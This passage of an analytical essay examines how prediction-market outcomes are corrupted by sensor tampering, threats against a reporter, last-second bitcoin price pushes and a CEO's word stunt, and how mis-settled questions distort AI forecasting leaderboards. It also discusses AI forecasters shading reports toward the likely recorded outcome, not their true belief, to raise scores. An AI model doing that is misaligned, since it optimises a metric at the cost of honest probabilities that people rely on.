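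The rules of that contract, quoted in Gizmodo's *Polymarket Bettors Allegedly Send Israeli Reporter Death Threats Demanding Changes to Article*, excluded intercepted missiles "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage." The contract would resolve to Yes if a warhead had hit the ground, and to No if the explosion came from the remains of a missile that Israel had shot down or if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

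Traders on the No side could point to the Israeli military's daily report, which mentioned no missile strike on 10 March, and some users on Discord suggested that the blast was shrapnel from an interception. Fabian had video of a large explosion, witness accounts, and verbal confirmation from the military. His version is more probable, though a military spokesman had nothing to add when reporters asked about the blast six days later.

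About $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*. While UMA's token holders debated the ruling, traders bet another $7 million. Nearly all of this money was bet after Fabian published his report, so he could not have taken it into account when deciding how thoroughly to check an explosion in a forest.

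The first messages Fabian received politely asked for a correction, but the senders became more insistent. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information*, which quotes Fabian's account, describes a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree to change the story, and a caller who posed as a lawyer investigating him for market manipulation. A journalist at another outlet asked him, on behalf of an acquaintance, to alter the report. The acquaintance turned out to have bet on the contract and had offered the journalist a share of the winnings.

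On 15 March someone calling himself Haim wrote that if Fabian made him lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you." Haim said Fabian could instead change the article and "end this with money in your pocket". Other messages mentioned Fabian's home, parents and siblings, and counted down the minutes he had left.

Fabian considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He checked with the military again and decided to leave the item unchanged, partly because he expected the bettors to make new demands if he gave in. He reported the threats to the police and published an account of them, and the threats stopped almost immediately. Polymarket condemned the harassment, said it had banned the accounts involved, and promised to pass their details to the authorities. The contract was still open on 16 March, and prices heavily favoured Yes.

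Banning bettors after the fact is a weak deterrent when they are anonymous and can open new accounts. Fabian told an interviewer from *The Atlantic* that, since the episode, he wonders whether people are betting on what he reports.

### Why these sources were easy targets

In both cases, large payments came to depend on information that its producer had gathered with few resources and for another purpose. The thermometer was there for aviation. According to Clubic, it stood beside a public road behind a fence one metre high, with no security camera facing it, and someone added a small padlock only after the suspicious readings. This protection was probably adequate while nobody could profit from a high reading. Fabian's news item was about 150 words long, and ordinary journalistic care was enough for readers who only wanted to know whether anyone had been hurt.

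Betting raises the reward for corrupting such a source but does not fund its protection. Météo-France and The Times of Israel receive no share of the bets and have no say in whether a contract relies on them. Researchers have proposed making dishonest UMA voters forfeit their stakes, but this would not help with the Paris contracts, because a voter who looks up the official reading, finds 22 °C and votes accordingly has followed the rules.

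The problem is older than electronic sensors. American betting pools in the 1920s paid out on the official temperatures printed in newspapers, and gamblers offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Automatic stations have replaced the officials who might accept such a bribe, but those officials might also have reported it.

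One remedy is to pay for a data source meant for settling contracts. Xweather, a commercial supplier, advertises settlement data from an independent third party and weather stations dedicated to particular contracts. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Kalshi made a deal with The Weather Company in August 2026 to strengthen the data behind its weather contracts. A paid supplier has a reason to guard its instruments, because it could lose customers if its readings are false.

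A market may still depend on a single source, however. Kalshi tells traders that only the source named in a market's rules counts, whatever other weather services report. Polymarket still relied on one station after it moved to Le Bourget. Aakash Gupta, a podcaster and prediction-market analyst cited by Clubic, objected that the move merely replaced one exposed station with another.

### Comparing several stations

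A change in the weather usually affects an area many kilometres across, so a sudden rise of five degrees at only one station is much more likely to come from a fault or a heater, such as a hairdryer, than from the weather. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April. Anyone could have compared the stations' readings the same night, without visiting the airport.

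A contract could build the comparison into its rules by settling on the median, or middle value, of three stations' readings. If the true highs are 18.2, 18.4 and 18.7 °C and someone heats the third station's sensor to 21.9, the average rises from 18.4 to 19.5 °C, but the median stays at 18.4. Heating the coolest station's sensor instead would raise the median to 18.7. As long as only one of the three readings is false, the median can't fall outside the range of the two true ones.

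A cheat would therefore have to corrupt two stations. How hard that is depends on when the median is taken. If the contract uses the median of the stations' daily highs, one person could heat one sensor, then drive to another and heat it later that day. If it takes the median at each moment and uses the highest of the day, the cheat has to heat both sensors at the same time.

The same arrangement protects against accidental faults. If each station reports a false high on 1% of days, independently of the others, two or more do so together on only about 0.03% of days. This calculation requires independence. Three websites that republish the Charles de Gaulle reading would all be wrong whenever that reading was wrong, and three stations that share faulty software might also fail together.

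Comparison is also much better at catching crude tampering than subtle tampering. The Paris jumps were easy to notice because they came in the evening, when the air was cooling, and went several degrees above the afternoon's high. Adding half a degree in mid-afternoon could have changed the winning contract and would have looked like an ordinary difference between two places, so nobody knows how often this kind of tampering has happened.

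Even when nobody cheats, stations a few kilometres apart will often give different winners for contracts one degree wide, so the rules have to specify in advance what happens when they disagree. If the rules cancelled the contract, a trader who was about to lose could recover the stake by heating any one of the stations. Using the median reading avoids this, but the median may not be the temperature at any place the traders had in mind. It also works less well for rainfall, because a storm can drench one gauge and miss the next, and the unusual reading may be the true one.

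Using several sources also takes longer than using one, because settlement has to wait for the slowest. Kalshi already waits for the US National Weather Service's final climate report, which usually comes out the following morning, before settling its daily temperature contracts. An overnight delay leaves time for an automatic comparison with other stations, but an inspection like Météo-France's may take far longer, and traders' money would be locked up until it finished. A researcher who scores AI forecasters holds nobody's money and can wait for months. For temperatures, a quicker partial defence is to settle on the day's average, since half an hour at five degrees too warm raises a 24-hour average by only a tenth of a degree.

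News reports are harder to compare than thermometers. Few people may have had reason to establish what exploded near Beit Shemesh on 10 March, and ten outlets repeating Fabian's item would have added no evidence. The contract also resolved to No if a strike was not confirmed. Requiring two independent confirmations within 48 hours would have made it harder to fake a strike but easier to suppress reports of a real one, because a bettor would have had to silence only one of two witnesses. A question writer has to judge whether a false report or a missing one is more likely, and for a minor event in wartime it is probably the missing one.

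### What a forecaster's record would show

Suppose an AI forecaster had studied the weather over Paris on the afternoon of 15 April and given 18 °C a 95% chance of being the day's high and 22 °C a 0.1% chance. Market prices implied the same 0.1% chance before the jump, according to Antena 3. Polymarket lets traders bet for or against each temperature separately, so a test built from its contracts could include both as Yes-or-No questions. The table compares the forecaster's scores if the high was 18 °C with its scores if the high is recorded as 22 °C.

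| Question | Forecast | Brier, high of 18 °C | Brier, high of 22 °C | Log, high of 18 °C | Log, high of 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the high be 18 °C? | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Will the high be 22 °C? | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Heating one sensor makes two excellent forecasts score as terrible ones. The tampering isn't visible in the record, because the question was clear, the source was official, and the recorded outcome matched the source. Removing disputed contracts from a test would have excluded those on the minerals deal and Zelenskyy's suit, but it doesn't help when the ruling followed the source exactly and nobody had grounds to challenge it.

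The false reading can also distort a comparison between the AI and the market. The price of 22 °C rose from 0.1% to 95% within half an hour as traders saw the new figure. A test using the market price from before the jump would penalise the traders as heavily as the AI. Comparing the AI's afternoon forecast with the market's closing price would instead make the traders look far more skilful, only because they had seen the later reading. An AI with a live feed from the station would have looked skilful for the same reason.

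A scorer can repair the Paris entries by checking old readings from neighbouring stations and excluding days when the official reading differs markedly from them. If Fabian had given in and the contract had resolved to No, the repair would have been harder, because the newspaper's website would have supported the ruling. A scorer would have needed an archived copy of the original report to notice the change. Other AI systems would also have found the altered report in their news searches and used it to estimate the chance of the next strike.

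## Changing the event to win the bet: five-minute bitcoin contracts

Outcome manipulation means changing an event, rather than its record, to profit from a bet or a forecast. For example, a trader who has bet that bitcoin's price will rise can raise it by buying enough bitcoin. She may then win because of her own purchases, even though the recorded outcome is accurate. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for this kind of manipulation in a Polymarket contract that runs for only five minutes. They concluded that several hundred traders had made $8.2 million this way in two months.

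### How a bet can pay for a push

Traders bet on whether bitcoin's price at the end of five minutes will be at or above its price at the start. An Up token pays one dollar if it is, and a Down token pays one dollar if it isn't. A new contract begins every five minutes, day and night. In the first eight weeks, the median contract had about 1,700 traders, who exchanged about 105,000 tokens.

Polymarket takes the prices from Chainlink, a service that publishes a median based on data from many exchanges. A median protects much less here than it does with thermometers, because the exchanges' prices are linked. If bitcoin becomes more expensive on Binance, the largest exchange, traders buy it elsewhere and sell it on Binance until the gap nearly closes. Binance's price is usually within about 0.025% of Chainlink's, and the two end up on the same side of the opening level about 85% of the time.

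The trader can decide a close contract by moving the price a few hundredths of a percent just before it ends, since the median price change over five minutes is 0.066%, or $66 for a bitcoin worth $100,000. She can then resell the bitcoin she bought to move the price. If she buys $1 million worth and sells it for 0.05% less, she loses $500 on the trade.

Suppose Down is the clear favourite, and she buys 10,000 Up tokens at 5 cents each, for another $500. If her push gives Up a 34% chance of winning, her expected payout is $3,400 and her expected profit is $2,400. In general, for someone who already holds N tokens, a push that costs c and raises the chance of winning from p to p′ is worthwhile when

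N(p′ − p) > c.

In a model that Dai and colleagues build around this comparison, dealers who quote bitcoin prices learn to expect pushes and react less to late purchases. An ordinary holder of an Up token is then less likely to benefit from a late recovery. In their numerical example, she pays 50 cents for a token that wins only 47% of the time.

Economists had largely stopped worrying about manipulation in prediction markets. Earlier studies mostly concerned people who traded to distort a contract's price, and better-informed traders can profit by betting against them. That defence fails when the manipulator can change the outcome, because a trader who correctly judged where bitcoin's price was heading can still lose.

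### The last ten seconds

Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, and Dai and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment. They compared trading on Binance from then until 8 April with trading between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of the bitcoin contracts in this series. They divided every five-minute period into 30 ten-second slices and measured the net order flow in each, which is the dollar value of purchases minus sales by traders who accepted a quoted price.

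Before the launch, the last ten seconds looked like the other slices. Afterwards, net order flow in those ten seconds, relative to the first 250 seconds, was about 50% higher than before, and the typical price movement in the last ten seconds was 15% larger.

About a tenth of the last slice's movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. If the late purchases had reflected real news about bitcoin, the price should have stayed at its new level.

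A change in bitcoin trading between 2025 and 2026 might have caused some of this, so Dai and colleagues also compared contracts within the same eight weeks. In about 6% of them, the Up token still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. A push is most likely to change the outcome in these contracts, and their late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the rest. More of the movement also reversed, about a quarter.

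Even in near-even contracts, however, three quarters of the movement remained after ten seconds. Some late trades may have reflected real information, and some pushes may have moved the price for longer. The reversal therefore suggests that pushes occurred but doesn't show how many contracts they affected.

### Overturned favourites

Dai and colleagues looked for the contracts most likely to contain a push by dividing the size of the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its median size in the first 25 slices. The median ratio was about 0.9. They flagged the top tenth of contracts (1,613 of 16,073), which had ratios of at least 16.11. This calculation uses neither the outcome nor Polymarket's prices, so it doesn't select upsets directly.

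The cutoff is a convention, so 1,613 is not an estimate of how many contracts someone manipulated. The score also tends to be higher in quiet periods, when its denominator is small. In a typical early slice, net order flow was $18,000 in flagged contracts and $43,000 in those Dai and colleagues call normal. Flagged contracts were also more common at weekends and overnight. Manipulators would have good reason to choose such times, because the same purchase moves the price further when few others are trading, but the formula would produce some of this pattern even without manipulation.

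The table shows how often the underdog won in normal contracts and in flagged contracts where the late order flow ran against the favourite.

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins, normal contracts | Underdog wins, push against the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100 cents | 1% | 34% |

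The last row is the most striking, and its 304 pushes are enough to rule out chance. But its two figures come from contracts selected differently. The 1% covers all normal contracts, whatever the direction of their late trading, while the 34% covers only contracts in which heavy late trading ran against the favourite. Such trading will overturn favourites whether or not the traders have bet on the contract. The table therefore shows that late trading can decide these contracts, but we need other evidence to know why people traded.

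The effect on an AI forecaster's score doesn't depend on their motive. Suppose the forecaster gives the favourite 95% ten seconds before the close. If the favourite loses with probability x, the expected Brier score is

(1 − x)(0.05)² + x(0.95)² = 0.0025 + 0.9x.

When the favourite loses 1% of the time, the score is about 0.012. When it loses 34% of the time, the score is about 0.31, which is worse than always answering 50%. The expected logarithmic score rises from 0.08 to 1.05.

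These figures describe the worst contracts. Another 300 pushes in the same price range went in the favourite's direction, and the favourite won 97% of those contracts. Across all 604 flagged contracts in the range, the favourite lost about 19% of the time, which gives the 95% forecast an expected Brier score of 0.17. The 304 pushes against strong favourites also occurred in only about 2% of all contracts, so a record covering every contract would be affected much less than one drawn mainly from quiet weekends.

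Correcting the record is harder than in Paris, because bitcoin really did close above or below its opening level. A scorer could exclude the flagged contracts, but some of their late trading probably followed real news. Excluding them would also remove surprises that forecasters should have allowed for, which would make overconfident forecasters look better than they are.

### Who profited

Every Polymarket trade appears on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets that had traded the contract. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 from them in total. The 821 wallets that met both conditions together gained $8.2 million in flagged contracts, or about $5,100 per contract. They made only about $6 per normal contract.

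They classed another 227 wallets as market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell. These lost $0.6 million in flagged contracts. The remaining wallets, mostly belonging to ordinary traders, lost $7.6 million.

The paper partly acknowledges a serious weakness in this way of identifying manipulators, noting that a trader could pass the test through luck or unrelated information. Even if every trader simply gambled, the most successful wallets in one set of contracts would show large profits there and roughly none elsewhere, which is the pattern Dai and colleagues report. Removing the winners would also make the remaining traders' losses look larger. A better test would choose the wallets using half of the flagged contracts and measure their profits in the other half.

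The data also don't show whether the people who held Up tokens were behind the bitcoin purchases in the alleged scheme. The blockchain shows which wallets held the tokens, but Binance's trade records give only prices, sizes and directions, not the buyers' names. The $8.2 million is therefore best read as the winnings of a group that probably includes manipulators.

### Could the buyers have been hedging?

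Late purchases of bitcoin may be hedging rather than manipulation. A market maker who has sold many Up tokens loses money if bitcoin rises, and can offset this risk by buying bitcoin. Those purchases could lift the price above its opening level even if the market maker did not intend to affect the contract.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that market makers' hedging explains the pushes. When Down is almost certain to win, a small change in bitcoin's price barely affects the value of an Up token, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet pushes overturned many favourites that were this strong. The timing also looks wrong for hedging. The market makers' exposure grew steadily, reaching about 1,350 tokens by the start of the last ten seconds, and a hedger would normally have bought bitcoin as it grew. But net buying on Binance stayed close to zero until 215 seconds into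 the contract, then totalled about $1.7 million in the last ten seconds alone.

These answers make it unlikely that hedging started the pushes, but hedging may have strengthened them. Once someone has moved bitcoin's price close to the opening level, the value of an Up token becomes very sensitive to that price again, which gives market makers a reason to buy bitcoin as a hedge. Dai and colleagues accept that hedging could follow a push in this way.

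### Longer contracts

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version since October 2025, settled from the same Chainlink prices. Many trading programs are active on the quarter-hour anyway, so Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour closes with other five-minute marks before and after the fifteen-minute contract launched. It raised late order flow by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They found no reversal attributable to the fifteen-minute contract. A lack of money at stake can't explain the difference, because the fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of its kind at the time.

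Their model attributes the improvement to the rarity of close finishes. Suppose a fraction π of traders know whether bitcoin is worth more or less than its opening price and trade accordingly, while the rest buy or sell at random. Each order then goes in the right direction with probability (1 + π)/2. After an even number n of orders, a push can decide the result only if purchases and sales are exactly equal in number, which happens with probability

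C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which half of the orders are purchases. With π at 0.3, this is 46% for two orders, 15% for ten and 3.5% for thirty. A long contract gives the price more time to move out of a manipulator's reach.

But this mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If bitcoin's price follows a random walk, near-ties are about 1/√3, or 58%, as common after fifteen minutes as after five, a much smaller drop than the one from 50% to 7%. Late trading also rose at most modestly in near-even fifteen-minute contracts, although a push would have worked there. Perhaps few traders had discovered the method by February 2026, when the data for this comparison end. If so, fifteen-minute contracts might become less safe as the method spreads.

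### Averaging the price

A second remedy is to settle on an average price instead of the price at one instant. Polymarket introduced this on 7 August 2026, with a 30-second average for the five-minute contract, and extended it to 60 seconds a week later. Suppose bitcoin stays $10 below the required level for the first 50 seconds of the last minute. Under the old rule, a push of just over $10 at the end would have been enough. To lift the 60-second average to the required level, someone would have to push the price up by $60, to $50 above that level, and hold it there for the last ten seconds.

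Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. They used their profit rule to identify 921 wallets in the first period, then followed the same wallets through the second. The wallets' profits in flagged contracts fell from $7.4 million to $8,000.

The fall in profits exaggerates the effect of the remedy. Only 323 of the 921 wallets were still trading the contract, and a group chosen for its past winnings would probably do worse in the next period even under the old rule. The contract results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on which wallets were chosen. Before the change, 27% of favourites priced at 90 cents or more lost after a push against them, compared with 0.7% in normal contracts. After the change to an average, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%.

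The extra late orders in near-even contracts also disappeared, which suggests the old settlement rule had attracted them. This doesn't rule out hedging, since market makers also have less to hedge in the last ten seconds once most of the average is fixed. Whatever the traders' motives, averaging removed most of the distortion from the outcomes. Traders might respond by spreading their purchases over the full minute, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence of this by the end of October.

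Someone designing a test for AI forecasters can use the same remedy without waiting for a market to adopt it. They could ask whether bitcoin's average price over the last minute will be higher than its average over the minute before the start, and calculate the answer from public price data. They would need to tell the forecasters this rule in advance. Copying Polymarket's old outcomes instead would keep the effects of the pushes.

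### The Coinbase earnings call

Moving the price of bitcoin takes money, but some events cost nothing to change. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call. Fortune (2025) reported that his list came from these bets. DL News quotes him as explaining that he was "a little distracted" because he "was tracking the prediction market".

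If Armstrong had no bet of his own and meant this as a joke, it doesn't meet the strict definition of outcome manipulation, but the effect on a forecaster is the same. An AI that studied earlier calls and gave "Web3" a 10% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81.

Neither remedy for the bitcoin contract helps here, because one person can say a word at any time and there is no price to average. A question writer could exclude words spoken in reference to a bet, but Armstrong could have worked "Web3" into an ordinary answer, and nobody could have proved why he said it. It is safer to ask about something he can't change by speaking, such as the company's revenue for the quarter that has just ended.

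### The American rule on manipulable contracts

Prediction markets that accept customers in the United States must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Registered markets may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", a requirement known as Core Principle 3. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that a market can certify for itself that a contract complies, but must give CFTC staff an analysis of how the contract settles and how well it resists manipulation.

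On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of these duties in an advisory, Letter No. 26-08, which Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes as generally supportive of the industry. Staff paid particular attention to contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as those on referees' decisions. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* says the advisory treats such contracts as particularly susceptible to manipulation. Contracts on the words used in an earnings call closely fit this description.

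Thousands of people trade bitcoin and nobody controls its price, but Dai and colleagues argue that the five-minute bitcoin contract raises exactly the concern behind Core Principle 3. Their data come from Polymarket's blockchain-based market, while that principle binds registered exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket US. The CFTC proposed a further rule on 10 June about the types of event contracts that exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

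For anyone choosing questions for an AI test, it is therefore more useful to compare the cost of changing an event with what someone could gain by changing it, including a better forecasting score, than just to count the people who control the event. A contract's listing on a registered exchange is only weak evidence that the cost would exceed the gain, because the exchange may have certified the contract itself and earns money when people trade it.

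## AI forecasting leaderboards: how questions are settled and what a wrong answer costs

An AI forecasting leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores on a shared set of questions. The best systems now score so close together that a few incorrectly settled questions could change their order. How likely this is depends on who settles the questions, and prediction markets settle many of them.

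### Where the answers come from

ForecastBench continually tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Market questions and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative as the sources of the market questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, ForecastBench's software collects new questions and resolutions every night. ForecastBench therefore uses Polymarket's own answers to Polymarket questions, including any mistakes by UMA's voters.

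Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives their general form, which is whether a quantity will be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast. A program can settle this by comparing two numbers, so no ruling is needed. But one question can have up to eight later dates, all compared with the same starting value, so an error in that value can make several answers wrong at once. In Murphy's sample, 200 dataset questions produced 591 answers.

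Alur and colleagues note that ForecastBench uses a language model to remove low-quality questions before anyone forecasts. In its discussion of the July 2026 results, ForecastBench's operator warns readers about chance and the age of the human forecasts, but not about questions being settled incorrectly.

Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) explains that human experts write the questions and specify how they will resolve. Metaculus's administrators then decide the answers, so these tournaments don't rely on prediction markets' rulings. An administrator's mistake can still affect ForecastBench, which takes some of its questions from Metaculus.

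When Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters in spring 2026, it used only the 99 questions that were identical in both groups' tournaments and had no "resolution issues", such as annulment. That phrase leaves room for judgment about which questions count.

MarketLiquid, the market-based test in the AIA Forecaster report, takes all its outcomes from one prediction market, which Alur and colleagues don't name. They included markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. They dropped any that had been open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, but none of these filters was based on whether a market's outcome was disputed.

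A language model then condensed each market's title and rules into a single question, which may leave out details that later determine the ruling. "Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May?" is a fair summary of the Strategy contract, but a forecaster can't tell from it whether a sale disclosed on 1 June counts.

Alur and colleagues also tried a method that requires no rulings on outcomes. They compared 1,750 forecasts on open markets with the market prices and found an average squared difference of 0.052. This method gives results immediately, but it measures agreement with traders rather than accuracy.

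### Standings in late 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. People and AI systems compete in the Cup on the same questions. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written during the summer by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, cautioned that such results are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

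Metaculus's spring comparison was stricter, and the humans narrowly won. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and did the same for ten leading bots. On a Yes-or-No question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their team's probability for the recorded outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. The bots averaged −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% confidence interval for the spring average runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a small lead for either side. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

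Cassi AI had the leading AI system on ForecastBench in July 2026. It was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The superforecasters remained first overall, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

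The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench. They answered different questions, so the leaderboard has to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that Metaculus published in May, examines several claims of parity, including that of the AIA Forecaster, and rejects them as conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster.

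The gap between AI forecasters and the best humans has closed quickly. In spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on market questions and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it had an interest in that lead, but the leaderboard did show it at the time. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions.

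### The cost of one wrong answer

As with the Paris temperature contracts, settling one question with the wrong answer can raise the Brier score of a 95% forecast from 0.0025 to 0.9025. That adds 0.009 to the forecaster's average over 100 questions.

The table compares this effect with the gaps between some leading forecasters. ForecastBench publishes a Brier Index, which Murphy defines as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. The third and fifth rows convert the index back to Brier scores. BLF is the forecasting system that Murphy built. The fifth row uses *The copier line*, which analyzes 423,396 resolved market forecasts by 527 entries (about 800 per entry) and puts Cassi one index point above the superforecasters.

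| Comparison | Questions | Gap in average Brier score | Effect of one flipped 95% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.0013 | 0.0118 |
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters, all ForecastBench questions | 498 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 |
| BLF and Cassi, ForecastBench market questions | 100 | 0.0046 | 0.0090 |
| AIA Forecaster and OpenAI's o3, MarketLiquid | 322 markets | 0.0066 | 0.0028 |
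| Cassi and superforecasters, market questions on the leaderboard | about 800 | about 0.005 | 0.0011 |

The MarketLiquid row counts markets because one wrong ruling affects all five questions drawn from a market.

A wrong answer hurts every forecaster who expected the true outcome, so the effect on a ranking is usually smaller than the last column suggests. If one forecaster gave the true outcome a probability of p and a rival gave it q, flipping the answer raises their scores by 2p − 1 and 2q − 1. The gap between them therefore changes by

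2(p − q).

The last column assumes the rival answered 50%, which scores 0.25 whichever way the question is settled. If the two forecasters gave 95% and 90%, the gap between their scores changes by only 0.1, or 0.001 when averaged over 100 questions. Among the 76 questions in the first row, settling even one such question wrongly would erase the superforecasters' lead if they had given the true outcome 95% and the AIA Forecaster had given it 90%.

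Metaculus's logarithmic scores are more sensitive to a wrongly recorded outcome when the event was near-certain. Suppose the bots give an event 99%, the professionals give it 95%, and it happens. The bots should gain 4 points, but they lose 161 if the outcome is wrongly recorded as No. Over 99 questions, this single error lowers the bots' average by 1.7 points, more than the professionals' lead in the spring tournament.

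Chance alone can produce larger changes than these. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. A reader who checks the confidence intervals would not conclude much from a lead that one wrong answer could reverse. But prizes depend on rank, and a buyer who wants the best AI forecaster may consider only the one ranked first. Adding questions also reduces the influence of chance, but it does not lower a steady rate of wrong answers.

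### Forecasting the record

An AI forecaster can improve its score by allowing for these mistakes. Suppose a share e of answers is flipped at random, and the forecaster believes that an event has probability p. The record will show Yes if the event happens and the answer is right, or if it doesn't happen and the answer is wrong. The probability of a recorded Yes is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

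This report also has the best expected score, because the Brier and logarithmic rules are proper. If e is 1%, a belief of 99.9% becomes a report of 98.9%, 90% becomes 89.2%, and 50% stays the same.

Ignoring the correction worsens the score of a forecaster with a 99.9% belief by only 0.0001 per question under the Brier rule, but by about 0.016 under the logarithmic rule, or 1.6 points on Metaculus's scale. A tournament with many near-certain questions would therefore give developers a good reason to make the correction.

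Some AI systems already allow for the chance that a question will be settled wrongly. Alur and colleagues describe a question on whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record "according to Wikipedia". OpenAI's o3 lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, partly to allow for a "Wikipedia-update" risk. The AIA Forecaster's final statistical step pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and would turn a combined forecast of 97% into 99.8%. Alur and colleagues treat o3's caution as a bias, and it may be one, but a small allowance for a wrong page also improves the expected score.

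Dhawka and colleagues interviewed the builder of a leading Metaculus bot about a question on how many places a certain website would list. The bot counted 29 dots on the site's map and saw that the page was last updated in 2022. It then found on LinkedIn that the page's author had changed jobs, which made an update unlikely, and gave 29 a 90% probability. The forecast did very well, and the builder was proud of the research behind it, which was mostly about the person who kept the record.

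This is harmless if people want to know what a website will list, but it can mislead them about the world. If a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing and the forecaster assumes an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a report of 1.1%, eleven times the true chance. A reader who knows the error rate e can work backwards from a report r to the belief (r − e)/(1 − 2e), but for rare events the result is very sensitive to e. A reader who assumes an error rate of 0.5% will infer a 0.6% chance that the dam fails.

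### Errors concentrated in one topic

Random errors rarely change a ranking by much because they affect all forecasters similarly. If 1% of answers are flipped at random, the expected Brier score rises by 0.006 for a forecaster that gives true outcomes an average probability of 80%, and by 0.005 for one that gives them 75%.

When the questions settled wrongly are concentrated in one topic, they mainly hurt the forecasters who understand that topic best. For example, a test might have 20 questions on geopolitics and 80 on other subjects. Forecaster A gives the true outcome 90% on geopolitics and 70% elsewhere, while B gives it 60% on geopolitics and 75% elsewhere. The table shows their average Brier scores when every question is settled correctly, and when two are settled wrongly in different places.

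| Wrong answers | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 0.082 | A |
| Two on other subjects | 0.082 | 0.092 | A |
| Two on geopolitics | 0.090 | 0.086 | B |

The last two rows both have an error rate of 2%, but B wins only when the errors are on the subject that A forecasts better.

Real models have uneven strengths too. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, four Claude models had average Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions settled after June 2025. On geopolitics, however, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, although their weather scores were close, at 0.123 and 0.129. The geopolitical gap is imprecise because it rests on only 34 questions, and a few wrong rulings could easily change it. The paper nevertheless describes Polymarket's settled outcomes as clean enough for analysis by topic.

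Disputes are also spread unevenly across topics. Wen and colleagues sorted 558 disputed Polymarket events and found that 31.5% were about sports, 20.4% about politics and 16.7% about cryptocurrency. These shares partly reflect how many contracts Polymarket offers on each topic, so they don't show that sports contracts are especially error-prone. A scorer would need to know how often contracts on each topic are settled wrongly, which nobody appears to have measured.

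### AI systems as arbitrators

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so several researchers have tested whether language models could do it. Wen and colleagues gave five models the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since been settled. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model judged every contract three times, and the researchers used its majority answer.

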